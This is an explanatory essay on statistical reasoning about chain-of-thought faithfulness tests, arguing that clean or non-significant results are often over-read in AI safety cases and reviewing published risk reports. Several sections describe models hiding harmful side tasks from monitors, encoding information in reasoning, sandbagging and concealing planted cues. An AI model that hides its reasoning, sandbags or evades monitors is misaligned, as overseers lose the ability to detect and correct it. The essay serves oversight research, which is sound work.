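# Showing that unfaithful reasoning is rare: equivalence tests, margins and sample sizes for AI safety cases

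## Why finding no unfaithful reasoning does not show there is none

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before it gives its final answer or takes an action. It helps the model with hard problems, and people can read it. A model that is about to cheat on a task may write down its plan first, and a person or a second model reading the text could catch it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell whether the model has some property of interest, such as misbehaving. Developers could lose it without meaning to, for example by changing the rewards in training or adopting new designs in which models no longer reason in words (*A Pragmatic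 Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

Reading a model's chain of thought helps only if it is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain of thought reports what actually led to the answer, and nothing about how language models work guarantees it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier research in which one group regards the chain of thought as a store for the model's intermediate computations, which need not communicate anything to a reader. Another group found that models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

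### Planted-cue tests and safety cases

Nobody can look up a model's real reasons and compare them with what it wrote, so researchers supply a reason themselves. Suppose a tester asks a model which of mercury, tin, lead and zinc melts at the lowest temperature, and it correctly answers mercury. The tester then asks the same question with a stray line in the prompt that reads "answer key: tin", and the model answers tin. The stray line very probably changed the answer. If the chain of thought mentions the answer key, the model has disclosed the influence. The reasoning is unfaithful if it instead justifies tin by its weak bonds and never mentions the key.

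Versions of the test differ, for instance in whether the cue points to a right or a wrong answer. *CRoS* (2026) describes a version that starts with questions the model answers correctly without help. The researchers add a cue, which they call a hint, that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. They use open-ended questions because a model could pick the planted option of a multiple-choice question by chance. A judge, here a second language model, then labels whether each chain of thought discloses the cue's influence. The unfaithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases (those in which the cue changed the answer) whose chain of thought does not disclose the influence.

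In a 2025 Anthropic test that planted a mix of right and wrong cues in multiple-choice questions, two models mentioned the cue only 25% and 39% of the time. The problem was clear without statistics, but statistics start to matter when a later model does well and its developer wants to use the result in a safety case.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. They note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes what a developer would need to base such an argument on reading the chain of thought, and concludes that the methods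 are not ready. A passed faithfulness test would be one piece of evidence for that argument.

Engineers from older industries distrust this kind of argument. Feakins and his co-authors complain that AI developers count a system as safe because they could not find anything wrong with it, whereas an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that Google DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that such tests could support the conclusion. Even if behavioural tests are acceptable evidence, the test may have been too small to detect a problem.

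### The statistical terms on one example

A developer compares a new model with its predecessor, using 100 influenced cases for each. The judge finds 10 undisclosed influences in the old model and 16 in the new one. For simplicity, we assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that the cases are independent.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that a statistical test is designed to reject. It is usually that there is no difference, which here means that the two models have the same unfaithfulness rate and the observed gap of 6 percentage points is due to chance.

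The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation were true. A standard test for two proportions gives about 0.21 here, so two equally faithful models would show a gap of 6 points or more in either direction about one time in five. Reading this as a 21% chance that the null hypothesis is true is a mistake, the first of 25 misreadings listed in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016).

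The *significance level* is the cut-off for the p-value. The tester fixes it before seeing the data, usually at 0.05. If the p-value is at or below the cut-off, the difference is "statistically significant" and the tester rejects the null hypothesis. The developer's p-value is 0.21, so the developer does not reject it.

A test like this can make two kinds of error. A *Type I error* is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means reporting a difference between two equally faithful models. The significance level limits how often this happens. A *Type II error* is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which here means missing a real difference.

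*Power* is the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when a stated alternative is true. For the ordinary test of a difference, the positive conclusion is that the models differ, and power is one minus the Type II error rate. The alternative has to be stated because power depends on the size of the difference. If the old model's true rate is 10% and the new model's is 20%, testing each model on 100 cases gives a power of about 51%, so the developer would miss a doubling of unfaithfulness about half the time.

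A *95% confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions, if its assumptions hold. For the gap between the two models, the interval runs from about −3 to +15 percentage points. The new model could therefore be slightly more faithful than the old one, or it could hide the cue far more often. When only the high end matters, testers use an *upper confidence bound*, the highest value still compatible with the data at the chosen confidence level.

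### Two ways of passing

"The model passed" can describe two quite different results. In one, the judge went through the influenced cases and flagged none of them. The trouble with this is easy to calculate. A model that hides the influence in 1 case out of 20 discloses it with probability 0.95 each time, so it gets through 20 cases without a failure with probability 0.95 to the power 20, which is about 36%. More than a third of the time, the developer would see a spotless record from a model with a real problem. The same calculation gives the chance of a spotless record for other rates and test sizes:

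| True unfaithfulness rate | 20 cases | 100 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 36% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Finding no failures in 20 cases gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 14% on the failure rate, so the model could still be concealing the cue one time in eight. Only cases in which the cue influenced the answer count towards the sample size. If a developer asks a model 500 questions but the cue changes only 20 answers, the sample size is 20.

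A comparison with no statistically significant difference can also be mistaken for good news. With a p-value of 0.21, our developer could correctly write that the new model "shows no significant change in faithfulness", but the interval includes declines of up to 15 points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), written for engineering students, explains that a non-significant p-value is consistent with two methods being equivalent and also with the experiment having too little power.

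A developer who wants to report no significant difference also has an incentive to test as few cases as possible. With 20 cases per model instead of 100, the chance of detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% drops from about a half to below a fifth.

### The warning from medicine

Medical statisticians have objected to this mistake for decades. In 1985 the *British Medical Journal* printed a proposal to outlaw the term "negative trial". Ten years later, in the same journal, Altman and Bland (1995) gave the objection its slogan with the title of a one-page note, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They wrote that calling a trial negative because its p-value exceeds 0.05 wrongly implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one.

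In a survey of 71 trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979, all with p-values above 0.1, only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. A similar sample from 1988 was no better. A later trial compared the drug octreotide with an established procedure for bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

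The case of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, had worse consequences. Only five of 24 trials in heart attack patients found a statistically significant effect, but the trials combined showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results for a long delay before doctors recognized the drug's value. A developer with several small faithfulness tests, none of them significant, could also be overlooking a real effect. Greenland and his co-authors give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10. Each would count as non-significant, but a standard method of combining them gives a p-value of 0.01.

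The warning has had limited success. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results, and found misreadings in every group. In research with Australian students, 39% of those who saw a significance test took a non-significant result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% of those who saw confidence intervals.

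### What a null result is worth

Taken literally, the slogan is false. Let H be the hypothesis that a model is unfaithful and E the event that the test catches it. The probability of H before the test is a weighted average of its probability if E happens and its probability if E does not:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

If catching the model would raise the probability of H, then failing to catch it must lower that probability, because the probability before the test is the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He adds that the absence of an observation can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce the observation, which here means the test's chance of catching unfaithful reasoning if it exists.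 Altman and Bland's slogan, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is consistent with this if it means that failing to find something does not by itself show that it is missing. They tell readers to ask first whether "no evidence" means that there is no information at all and, if there are data, to look at the size of the association and the interval around it.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence from a test result is. It is the probability of the result if the model is unfaithful at some stated rate, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unfaithful by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence that the model is acceptable.

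If the only two possibilities are an unfaithfulness rate of 1 in 20 and perfect faithfulness, the probability of finding no failures in 20 cases is 0.36 under the first and 1 under the second, a likelihood ratio of 0.36. Someone who thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of the 1 in 20 rate at about 26%, down from 50%, so the clean record is only weak evidence of faithfulness. With 100 clean cases the ratio is 0.006, and that probability falls below 1%. Perfect faithfulness is a demanding standard, though. If "acceptable" means a rate of 1 in 100, the ratios rise to 0.44 for 20 cases and 0.016 for 100. A clean record then does less to distinguish the two possibilities, because an acceptable model would also fail occasionally.

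Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the likelihood ratio for tests that try to provoke harmful outputs, and the same formula applies here. For n independent trials without a failure, the ratio is ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ, where q₁ is the probability that one trial exposes a failure in an unacceptable model and q₀ is the same probability for an acceptable one. Both probabilities depend on how often failures are detected as well as how often they occur. If the true rate of concealed influences is 1 in 20 and the judge notices all of them, the ratio for 20 clean cases against a perfectly faithful model is 0.36. If the judge notices only half, q₁ falls to 0.025 and the ratio rises to 0.60. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault, and Kaur remarks that almost no laboratory reports q₁.

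The strength of the evidence from a clean record also depends heavily on the harm rates being compared. By Kaur's numbers, a clean record on a benchmark of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 by 0.77, which is a small change. For 1 in 100 against 1 in 200, the factor is about 0.07. So it is also wrong to dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, as Kaur says. At these higher rates, even a record with one failure in 520 favours the safer hypothesis, because a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would be expected to produce about five.

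Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the probabilistic account because scientists who study the deep past draw conclusions from missing evidence that they had little reason to expect. Brewer argues that such appeals are legitimate because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. That may well be right for the study of the deep past, but a tester who plants cues can decide how many to plant, and so has much less need to justify conclusions this way.

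The likelihood ratio also applies to significance tests. If we know only that the result was not significant, the ratio is one minus the power, divided by one minus the significance level. Doctors use the same formula for a negative test result, with the test's sensitivity in place of power, and Browner and Newman develop the analogy in *Are All Significant P Values Created Equal?* Our developer had 51% power against a doubling, so the ratio is 0.49/0.95, or about 0.52. With 90% power it would be 0.105, which just misses the threshold of 0.1 that MedCalc's *Likelihood ratio* gives as a rule of thumb for strong diagnostic evidence. Altman and Bland put the octreotide trial's chance of a significant result at 5% if the treatments really differed by the stated amount. At the usual significance level, the chance would also have been 5% if the treatments did not differ. The ratio is therefore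 1, and the trial's failure to reach significance gave no information about whether the treatments differed by that amount or not at all.

But "not significant" is a crude summary, and a developer who has the counts should use them. The observed gap of 6 points is closer to the 10 points of a true doubling than to zero. The counts of 10 and 16 are about 1.3 times as probable if the true rates are 10% and 20% as they are if both models share a rate of 13%. So the data that the developer records as "no significant change" fit a doubling very slightly better than they fit no change. More power would not remove this risk. Greenland and his co-authors warn that even when a test has 90% power against an alternative, the data can give a non-significant result and still fit the alternative better than the null hypothesis.

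### Power calculated after the event

All the power figures so far assume a difference that someone chose without looking at the result, such as a doubling. Some people take a shortcut and use the difference that the test observed, which gives what statisticians call observed power. They reason that if observed power was high and the test still found no significant difference, there was probably no real difference to find. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals recommending power calculations after a study, and noted that widely used statistical software such as SPSS supplied observed power with its results.

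Observed power cannot show that a study which found no significant evidence of unfaithful reasoning was sensitive enough to detect it, because the p-value already determines observed power. In a one-sided z-test with a 0.05 threshold, a p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower observed power. A non-significant result from that test therefore never has high observed power.

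Worse, the shortcut ranks results in the wrong order. Our developer's result of 16 undisclosed influences against 10 has an observed power of about 24%. If the new model had shown 12 instead of 16, the two models would look almost identical, the p-value would rise to about 0.65, and observed power would fall to about 7%. Under the shortcut, 16 against 10 counts as better evidence that the models do not differ, because its observed power is higher. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

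In a more respectable-looking variant, the analyst calculates how large a true difference would have to be for the test to detect it with high probability, then treats that size as an upper limit on the true difference. Their counterexample is an estimate of 2 with a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of 1.0255. The result just misses significance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The test had about 97% power to detect a true value of 4, so an analyst using this variant would rule out 4, even though it lies inside the interval and the data do not contradict it. Greenland (2012), writing for epidemiologists, likewise argues that using power to interpret data should be discouraged more widely.

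Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) defends some uses of power after a study is over. It points out that researchers routinely plan new studies around an effect size from an old one, and that this estimate is just as uncertain before the new study as it was after the old one. In one of its examples, the power of a single completed study could lie anywhere between 6% and 99%. It also argues that power estimates across many studies can expose a literature with too many successes to be credible. But it agrees with Hoenig and Heisey about a single non-significant result, which is the case that matters for a passed faithfulness test. Kaur's template for reporting a clean result has a line for "observed power", a label that can mislead because it refers there to power against a difference that the tester specified beforehand. The paradox does not apply to that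 kind of power.

Hoenig and Heisey recommend that researchers use the confidence interval instead. To show that a difference is negligible, they recommend reversing the null hypothesis, so that the test assumes a large difference and researchers need evidence to reject that assumption.

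## How risk reports and safety cases use faithfulness tests that were passed

In its public risk assessments, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a null result from a test for hidden meaning in the chain of thought. It publishes a system card with each new model, describing the tests it ran. Every few months it also publishes a risk report, which assigns an overall level of catastrophic risk based on those tests and the company's safeguards.

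Planted-cue tests look for something the model left out of its reasoning. A different worry is that the reasoning contains information a reader can't see, which is usually called encoded reasoning or steganography. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the example of a model that stores one bit of information by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list, and uses that bit later in its reasoning.

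### The paraphrase test

If the hidden information lies in word choice or punctuation, paraphrasing the text should erase most of it. Following a procedure that Roger published in 2025, Anthropic collected 11,000 mathematics transcripts from the training of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a chain of thought and a final answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase the reasoning. Anthropic then gave a small amount of further training to two copies of the Opus 4.6 base model, the version that exists before it is trained to be an assistant. One copy learned to reason from the original texts and the other from the paraphrases. Both then attempted each question of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, 16 times.

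If the originals contained a useful code, only the first copy could have learned it, so that copy should have scored higher. Anthropic found that the two copies performed very similarly. In the system card for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports the same outcome from a second run of the test.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 11,000 | 9,000 |
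| Test questions | AIME 2025 | internal mathematics benchmark, size not stated |
| Attempts per question | 16 | 16 |
| Accuracy of each copy | in a chart only | in a chart only |
| 95% interval for each accuracy | error bars in the chart | error bars in the chart |
| Interval for the difference | none | none |
| Margin | none | none |

The last two rows are the serious gaps. A margin would have set in advance the largest loss of accuracy that Anthropic considers negligible, and an interval for the difference would show how large a loss is consistent with the data. Without them, "very similar" is a judgement based on how two results look on a chart.

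AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so each copy made 480 attempts. If each copy succeeded on about 80% of its attempts (a figure chosen only for illustration) and the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 5 percentage points either side of the observed gap. Repeated attempts at one question are not independent, so the real interval could be narrower or wider. If both copies solved nearly every question, there would be no room for a difference to appear. Anthropic also describes only one copy for each kind of text, so we can't tell from the result how much two copies trained on identical texts would have differed by chance.

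The test might also have missed a code if there was one, because the paraphrase might preserve part of it. Anthropic evidently considered this, because it rewrote the paraphrasing instructions after an earlier version produced paraphrases that tended to repeat large chunks of the original. A small amount of training might also be too little for a base model to learn a code that the full model developed over long reinforcement learning (training by reward). Neither card describes running the test on a model known to encode its reasoning, which would have settled both doubts.

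A more basic limitation is that a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing can only reveal a code that helps the model do mathematics. If a model used punctuation to keep track of whether it was being tested, its score would not drop.

Anthropic ran the test on transcripts from checkpoints, versions of the models saved before training ended, because repeating it on the final models would have been expensive. The checkpoints came after most of the reinforcement learning, and Anthropic expects encoded reasoning to emerge gradually if it emerges at all. The shortcut seems reasonable, but applying the result to the released model requires the additional assumption that encoded reasoning did not emerge suddenly after the checkpoints.

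### From "very similar" to "does not"

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic concludes fairly cautiously that most of the information the model uses from its reasoning on mathematics tasks is likely to be understandable to people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, omits both "most" and "likely". It states that the model's ability to complete mathematics problems "is not hindered" by the paraphrase, "demonstrating" that in this domain the model "does not use its reasoning text in human-illegible ways".

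This wording also misdescribes the experiment slightly. It suggests that Anthropic swapped the text a working model was using, but Anthropic compared two retrained copies. More importantly, the risk report turns a small observed difference into a claim that no code is in use. The card supports only a claim about how much such a code could be contributing to accuracy.

The risk report then extends the result beyond mathematics. Anthropic reasons that mathematics is among the heavily trained subjects in which hidden reasoning should help most, and says it is optimistic that the result generalizes. It also expects, "without direct evidence", that Opus 4.6 does not generally put encoded content in its output. From these judgments, and from tests with the chain of thought monitored or switched off, it concludes that the model is unlikely to be able to design very complex sabotage plans in secret,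 or to pass them to other copies of itself through a high-capacity code. Anthropic is candid about the weakest step in this inference from school competition problems to sabotage planning, but a reader who sees only the conclusion would not know that it rests partly on a chart without a margin.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, repeats "not hindered" and "demonstrating" from February but improves on the earlier text by making weaker claims elsewhere. It limits the inference to "this domain" and leaves out the argument that the result should generalize. In February, Anthropic wrote that information missing from the readable text "cannot be used" in step-by-step thinking. In April, it wrote that the benefits of the reasoning text "probably" do not include the benefits of that information.

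### The rest of Anthropic's argument

Although its models passed this test, Anthropic says in both documents that it has "little confidence" that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. It cites earlier studies in which models left out unflattering information, and it warns that reading the chain of thought is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic adds that the model probably does not encode its reasoning but may still not always write down what a monitor would need to know.

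Anthropic defends a narrower claim, that the model does not reliably hide or misrepresent the step-by-step reasoning in its text. The model can leave things out, but it must then work with them in its internal computation, where Anthropic thinks it can do much less. However, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 does somewhat better when it receives meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, so some useful computation is unconnected to what the text says. Anthropic considers this a much smaller risk because such computation must run almost entirely in parallel, with hardly any step building on an earlier one.

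Anthropic's own tests also show how often models can leave things out of their reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a model receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, with instructions to complete both without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time. Opus 4.6 was therefore much better at keeping the side task out of its reasoning. This is compatible with its passing the paraphrase test, because a model can leave something out of its reasoning without writing in code.

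The broader case that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous hidden goals has three parts, and Anthropic says that none is sufficient alone. Earlier models with similar training showed no warning signs in wide use, an assessment of Opus 4.6 itself found no evidence of such goals, and the model is probably not capable of hiding them from that assessment. The paraphrase test supports the third part. All three parts rely on the absence of findings, but in some places Anthropic has counts from which an upper bound can be calculated. It re-ran 9,000 past requests from its own coding work with Opus 4.6, and its check flagged no sabotage. It also graded 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests and found no explicit sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. If the checks missed nothing and the cases were independent, the 95% upper confidence bounds would be about 0.03% for sabotage and 0.3%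 for explicit sandbagging. The first assumption is the problem, because Anthropic itself warns that sufficiently subtle sandbagging, with no trace in the text, could easily escape an assessment like this one.

Several lines of evidence are better than one as long as a single mistake cannot undermine them all. In February, Anthropic supported its claim about reasoning with the premise that it does not directly reward models in training for making their reasoning look a particular way. A model rewarded for good-looking reasoning may learn to write what the grader likes. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic mentioned one technical error, which affected less than 0.01% of training episodes. In April, it disclosed an error that had exposed chains of thought to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and said that the error had also affected the training of Opus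 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. If it did, it would weaken the paraphrase test and every other check that involves reading the chain of thought, because they all depend on the same premise.

By April, Anthropic was describing its evidence that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out complex covert tasks as "moderately strong". It gave three reasons for not rating the evidence higher: the tests do not closely match the tasks of interest, they put the secret in the prompt (which may make the secret unrealistically hard to keep), and the model might have been sandbagging.

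### What outside reviewers and later tests add

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed this line of argument since Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Its main disagreement with the pilot was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this being obvious from the evaluations (METR, 2025). METR considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities, and the objection only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion. In the full review, it called the pilot's reasoning mostly clear, with a few issues.

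METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6. In reviewing the March version, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR (2026) reached the same verdict on the February version. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Part of METR's confidence therefore came from another null result, the lack of major incidents after release, which no developer can have before releasing a model.

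Anthropic's rating has since worsened. In February it put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible", and in April it called the corresponding risk very low but higher than for previous models. According to a blogger's summary of the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings then moved from "very low" to "low". The rating combines a model's tendencies and abilities with the company's monitoring and security, so it reflects more than any single test of reasoning. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. The April disclosure of the 8% error was one example, and without it outsiders could not have known that a premise had failed.

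Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, has no separate section on the paraphrase test. Anthropic ran tests of monitorability instead. In one, it told Mythos 5 to follow an instruction about its chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word, while answering difficult questions. A model that is less able to do this should also be less able to hide things from a monitor. Mythos 5 showed limited control with the prompt from the original research, but substantially more with a prompt that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tuned for the purpose. On SHADE-Arena, an optimized prompt also raised the model's rate of undetected success from nearly zero to 9.2%. Anthropic concluded that default evaluations can substantially understate this ability. The default prompts alone would have given two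 reassuring results that reflected the choice of prompt more than the model's ability.

Anthropic used part of OpenAI's monitorability suite but rightly skipped the tests that intervene on a model's input, because earlier Claude models had reacted too weakly to these interventions for the results to be informative. A less careful developer could have run the tests anyway and reported finding no problem.

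In the card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. That does not show that the model encodes anything, but it is a reason not to assume that the paraphrase results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview hold for their successors.

### Schulz's two-part safety case

Anthropic's reports combine many kinds of evidence, which makes it hard to see how much depends on faithfulness. Schulz's *Concrete Roadmap* (October 2025) proposes a safety case with a clearer, two-part structure. First, the developer shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without a chain of thought. Second, the developer shows that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought makes possible.

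The first part needs to put an upper bound on how often the model succeeds at a dangerous task without a chain of thought. For some tasks, that bound will be too high to help. Opus 4.6 completed the SHADE-Arena side task unnoticed in 16% of runs with its reasoning switched off, compared with 18% with monitored reasoning. In findings included in Anthropic's June card, the UK AI Security Institute reports that Mythos 5 can often carry out both the main task and the harmful one without reasoning in text, though its attacks then tend to be less subtle. Anthropic limits its own claim to complex plans, arguing that a model must write these out.

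The second part rests on several premises that need different kinds of support. One is that the model reasons in words. Schulz's roadmap treats the alternative, "neuralese", as a threat to monitoring because the model would pass long chains of internal numbers from step to step, with no text to read. A developer can check this premise by looking at how it built the model, without sampling or a bounded claim.

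Another premise is that the words mean what they appear to mean. Schulz distinguishes three ways this could fail: the model's language could drift from ordinary usage, the model could hide a message in innocent-looking text, or it could reason in a way too alien for people to follow. The paraphrase test mainly addresses hidden messages. Here the developer needs to bound how much the model gains from meaning that a reader cannot see.

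Finally, the monitor has to notice dangerous reasoning that is stated plainly. Showing this requires an upper bound on how often the monitor misses such reasoning, and a check that the model does not leave the dangerous part out. The unfaithfulness rate from a planted-cue test belongs in this step. The SHADE-Arena results for Opus 4.6 show that a paraphrase test cannot replace it.

### One argument, premise by premise

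Anthropic's February argument about encoded reasoning in Opus 4.6 comes down to six lines:

1. Paraphrasing erases most of any code in the chain of thought.
2. If the original texts contained a code that helps with mathematics, a copy trained on them would learn it and outscore a copy trained on paraphrases.
3. The two copies scored about the same. (No difference found.)
4. So the model does not use a code when it reasons about mathematics. (Absent.)
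5. Mathematics is among the subjects in which a code would help most, so the model probably does not use one elsewhere.
6. So if the chain of thought does not openly discuss a topic, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it.

The argument moves from "no difference found" to "absent" between lines 3 and 4. Anthropic hedges lines 5 and 6, writing that it is "optimistic" and "expects" the conclusion to hold. It limits line 4 to one subject, but for that subject it presents the absence as demonstrated.

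Even if lines 1 and 2 are both true, line 3 supports only an upper limit on how much a code could add. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the copy trained on the original texts scores 1 percentage point higher, with a 95% interval for the difference from −4 to 6. A loss of up to 6 points from paraphrasing is then consistent with the data. If the paraphrase removes only half of the code's benefit, the full benefit could be as large as 12 points. An accurate line 4 would therefore read: "On problems like these, a code that helps with mathematics adds at most 12 percentage points to accuracy, at 95% confidence."

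Anthropic would have to say whether 12 points is small enough, and it would have to have decided this before seeing the scores. Line 5 would then have to extend an upper limit, rather than an absence, from competition mathematics to the planning of sabotage. Line 6 would no longer follow as written, because a code that contributes up to 12 points could itself be step-by-step reasoning that no reader can see.

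## What the unfaithfulness rate measures

Suppose a developer claims with 95% confidence that a model's unfaithfulness rate is at most 5%. Nobody can check or use that claim until the developer says which tasks the model worked on, what kind of cue the tester planted, what counted as disclosing it, and which cases were included in the denominator. Each of these choices can move the rate by much more than 5 percentage points, and they vary between published tests.

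### The planted-cue design from 2023 to 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the planted-cue test to Turpin and colleagues. In 2023 they gave models reasoning tasks whose prompts contained a cue favouring one answer, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options or the opinion of a supposed authority. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, but their explanations did not mention the cue.

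In the 2025 test mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They found unfaithfulness rates of 75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude was the more faithful of the two with the more worrying cues, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. It disclosed those cues 41% of the time, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-R1. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models in training for following cues to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the cues in over 99% of cases and, in most of the test settings, disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

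Both models are now old. Young's March 2026 study covers 12 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and 498 multiple-choice questions. Young followed the procedure described earlier, with cues that point to a randomly chosen wrong option, but kept the questions that the models got wrong without a cue.

Five kinds of text cue changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement of the cue in 7,161 of those runs, so the unfaithfulness rate was 30.3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 60.3% for Seed-1.6-Flash, and model size explained very little of the difference.

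### How the definition changes the number

Young's results, set beside Anthropic's, show how far the rate moves when only the definition or the test changes:

| What changes | Models | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of cue | all 12 | 64.5% if the cue is the model's own supposed earlier answer | 20.6% if the cue comes from a stolen answer key |
| Kind of cue | Qwen3.5-27B | 75.8% for an expert's opinion | 3.6% for the answer an automatic grader expects |
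| Weighting of cues | all 12 | 30.3% if every case counts equally | 36.7% if every kind of cue counts equally |
| Where the disclosure must appear | GPT-OSS-120B | 7% if the chain of thought is enough | 100% if it must be in the final answer |
| Version of the test | DeepSeek-R1 | 61% in Anthropic's | 25% in Young's |

Models mostly failed to mention the cues that involve social pressure, but mentioned the ones that involve breaking rules fairly often. Young had expected them to omit the subtler cues. A developer could therefore lower a model's unfaithfulness rate by testing it with more stolen answer keys and fewer expert opinions. The mix of cues can also lower the rate by accident. The stolen key changed more answers than any other cue, so it accounts for almost a third of the influenced cases and pulls the overall rate down.

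GPT-OSS-120B usually mentioned the cue while reasoning but never in its reply to the user. Its row comes from a keyword search, which is cruder than a judge, but the gap between reasoning and reply is too large for that to matter much. A bound on what the chain of thought leaves out gives no assurance to someone who sees only the reply.

The two results for DeepSeek-R1 are the hardest to reconcile, because both tests are meant to measure the same thing in the same model. Young offers three explanations: more explicit cues, a possible update to the model by its provider, and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even within Young's own data, a second scoring method gave an overall rate of 17.4% instead of 30.3%.

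Whether a model has disclosed its use of a clue depends partly on the definition of faithfulness. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) gives the example of a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2 and that it wonders what 16 plus 7 is, then answers 23. This is unfaithful under a strict definition, because the model lied about where the calculation came from, but faithful under METR's relaxed definition, because every major step of the reasoning is readable.

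The measured unfaithfulness rate depends on how faithfulness is defined. METR found that models were not reliably faithful by the strict standard, even with complicated clues. By the relaxed standard, it found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs with clues too complicated for the model to use without written reasoning. The relaxed standard is probably enough for a monitor meant to catch a model using a clue, since a calculation attributed to a dream would look suspicious, but it is not enough to show that the model truthfully reports what influenced it.

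### Why disclosing the cue is not enough

A faithful chain of thought has to disclose a cue that changed the answer, but one that does so can still mislead. In the earlier question about melting points, the prompt contains "answer key: tin". A model might write that it worked out the answer from tin's weak bonds and then checked it against the key. That discloses the cue, but if the model actually copied the key and made up the chemistry afterwards, its account of its reasoning is false.

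An upper bound on how often the model fails to disclose planted cues lets the developer claim only that the model rarely omits influences of that kind. It does not bound the rate of unfaithful reasoning in general, which could be far more common.

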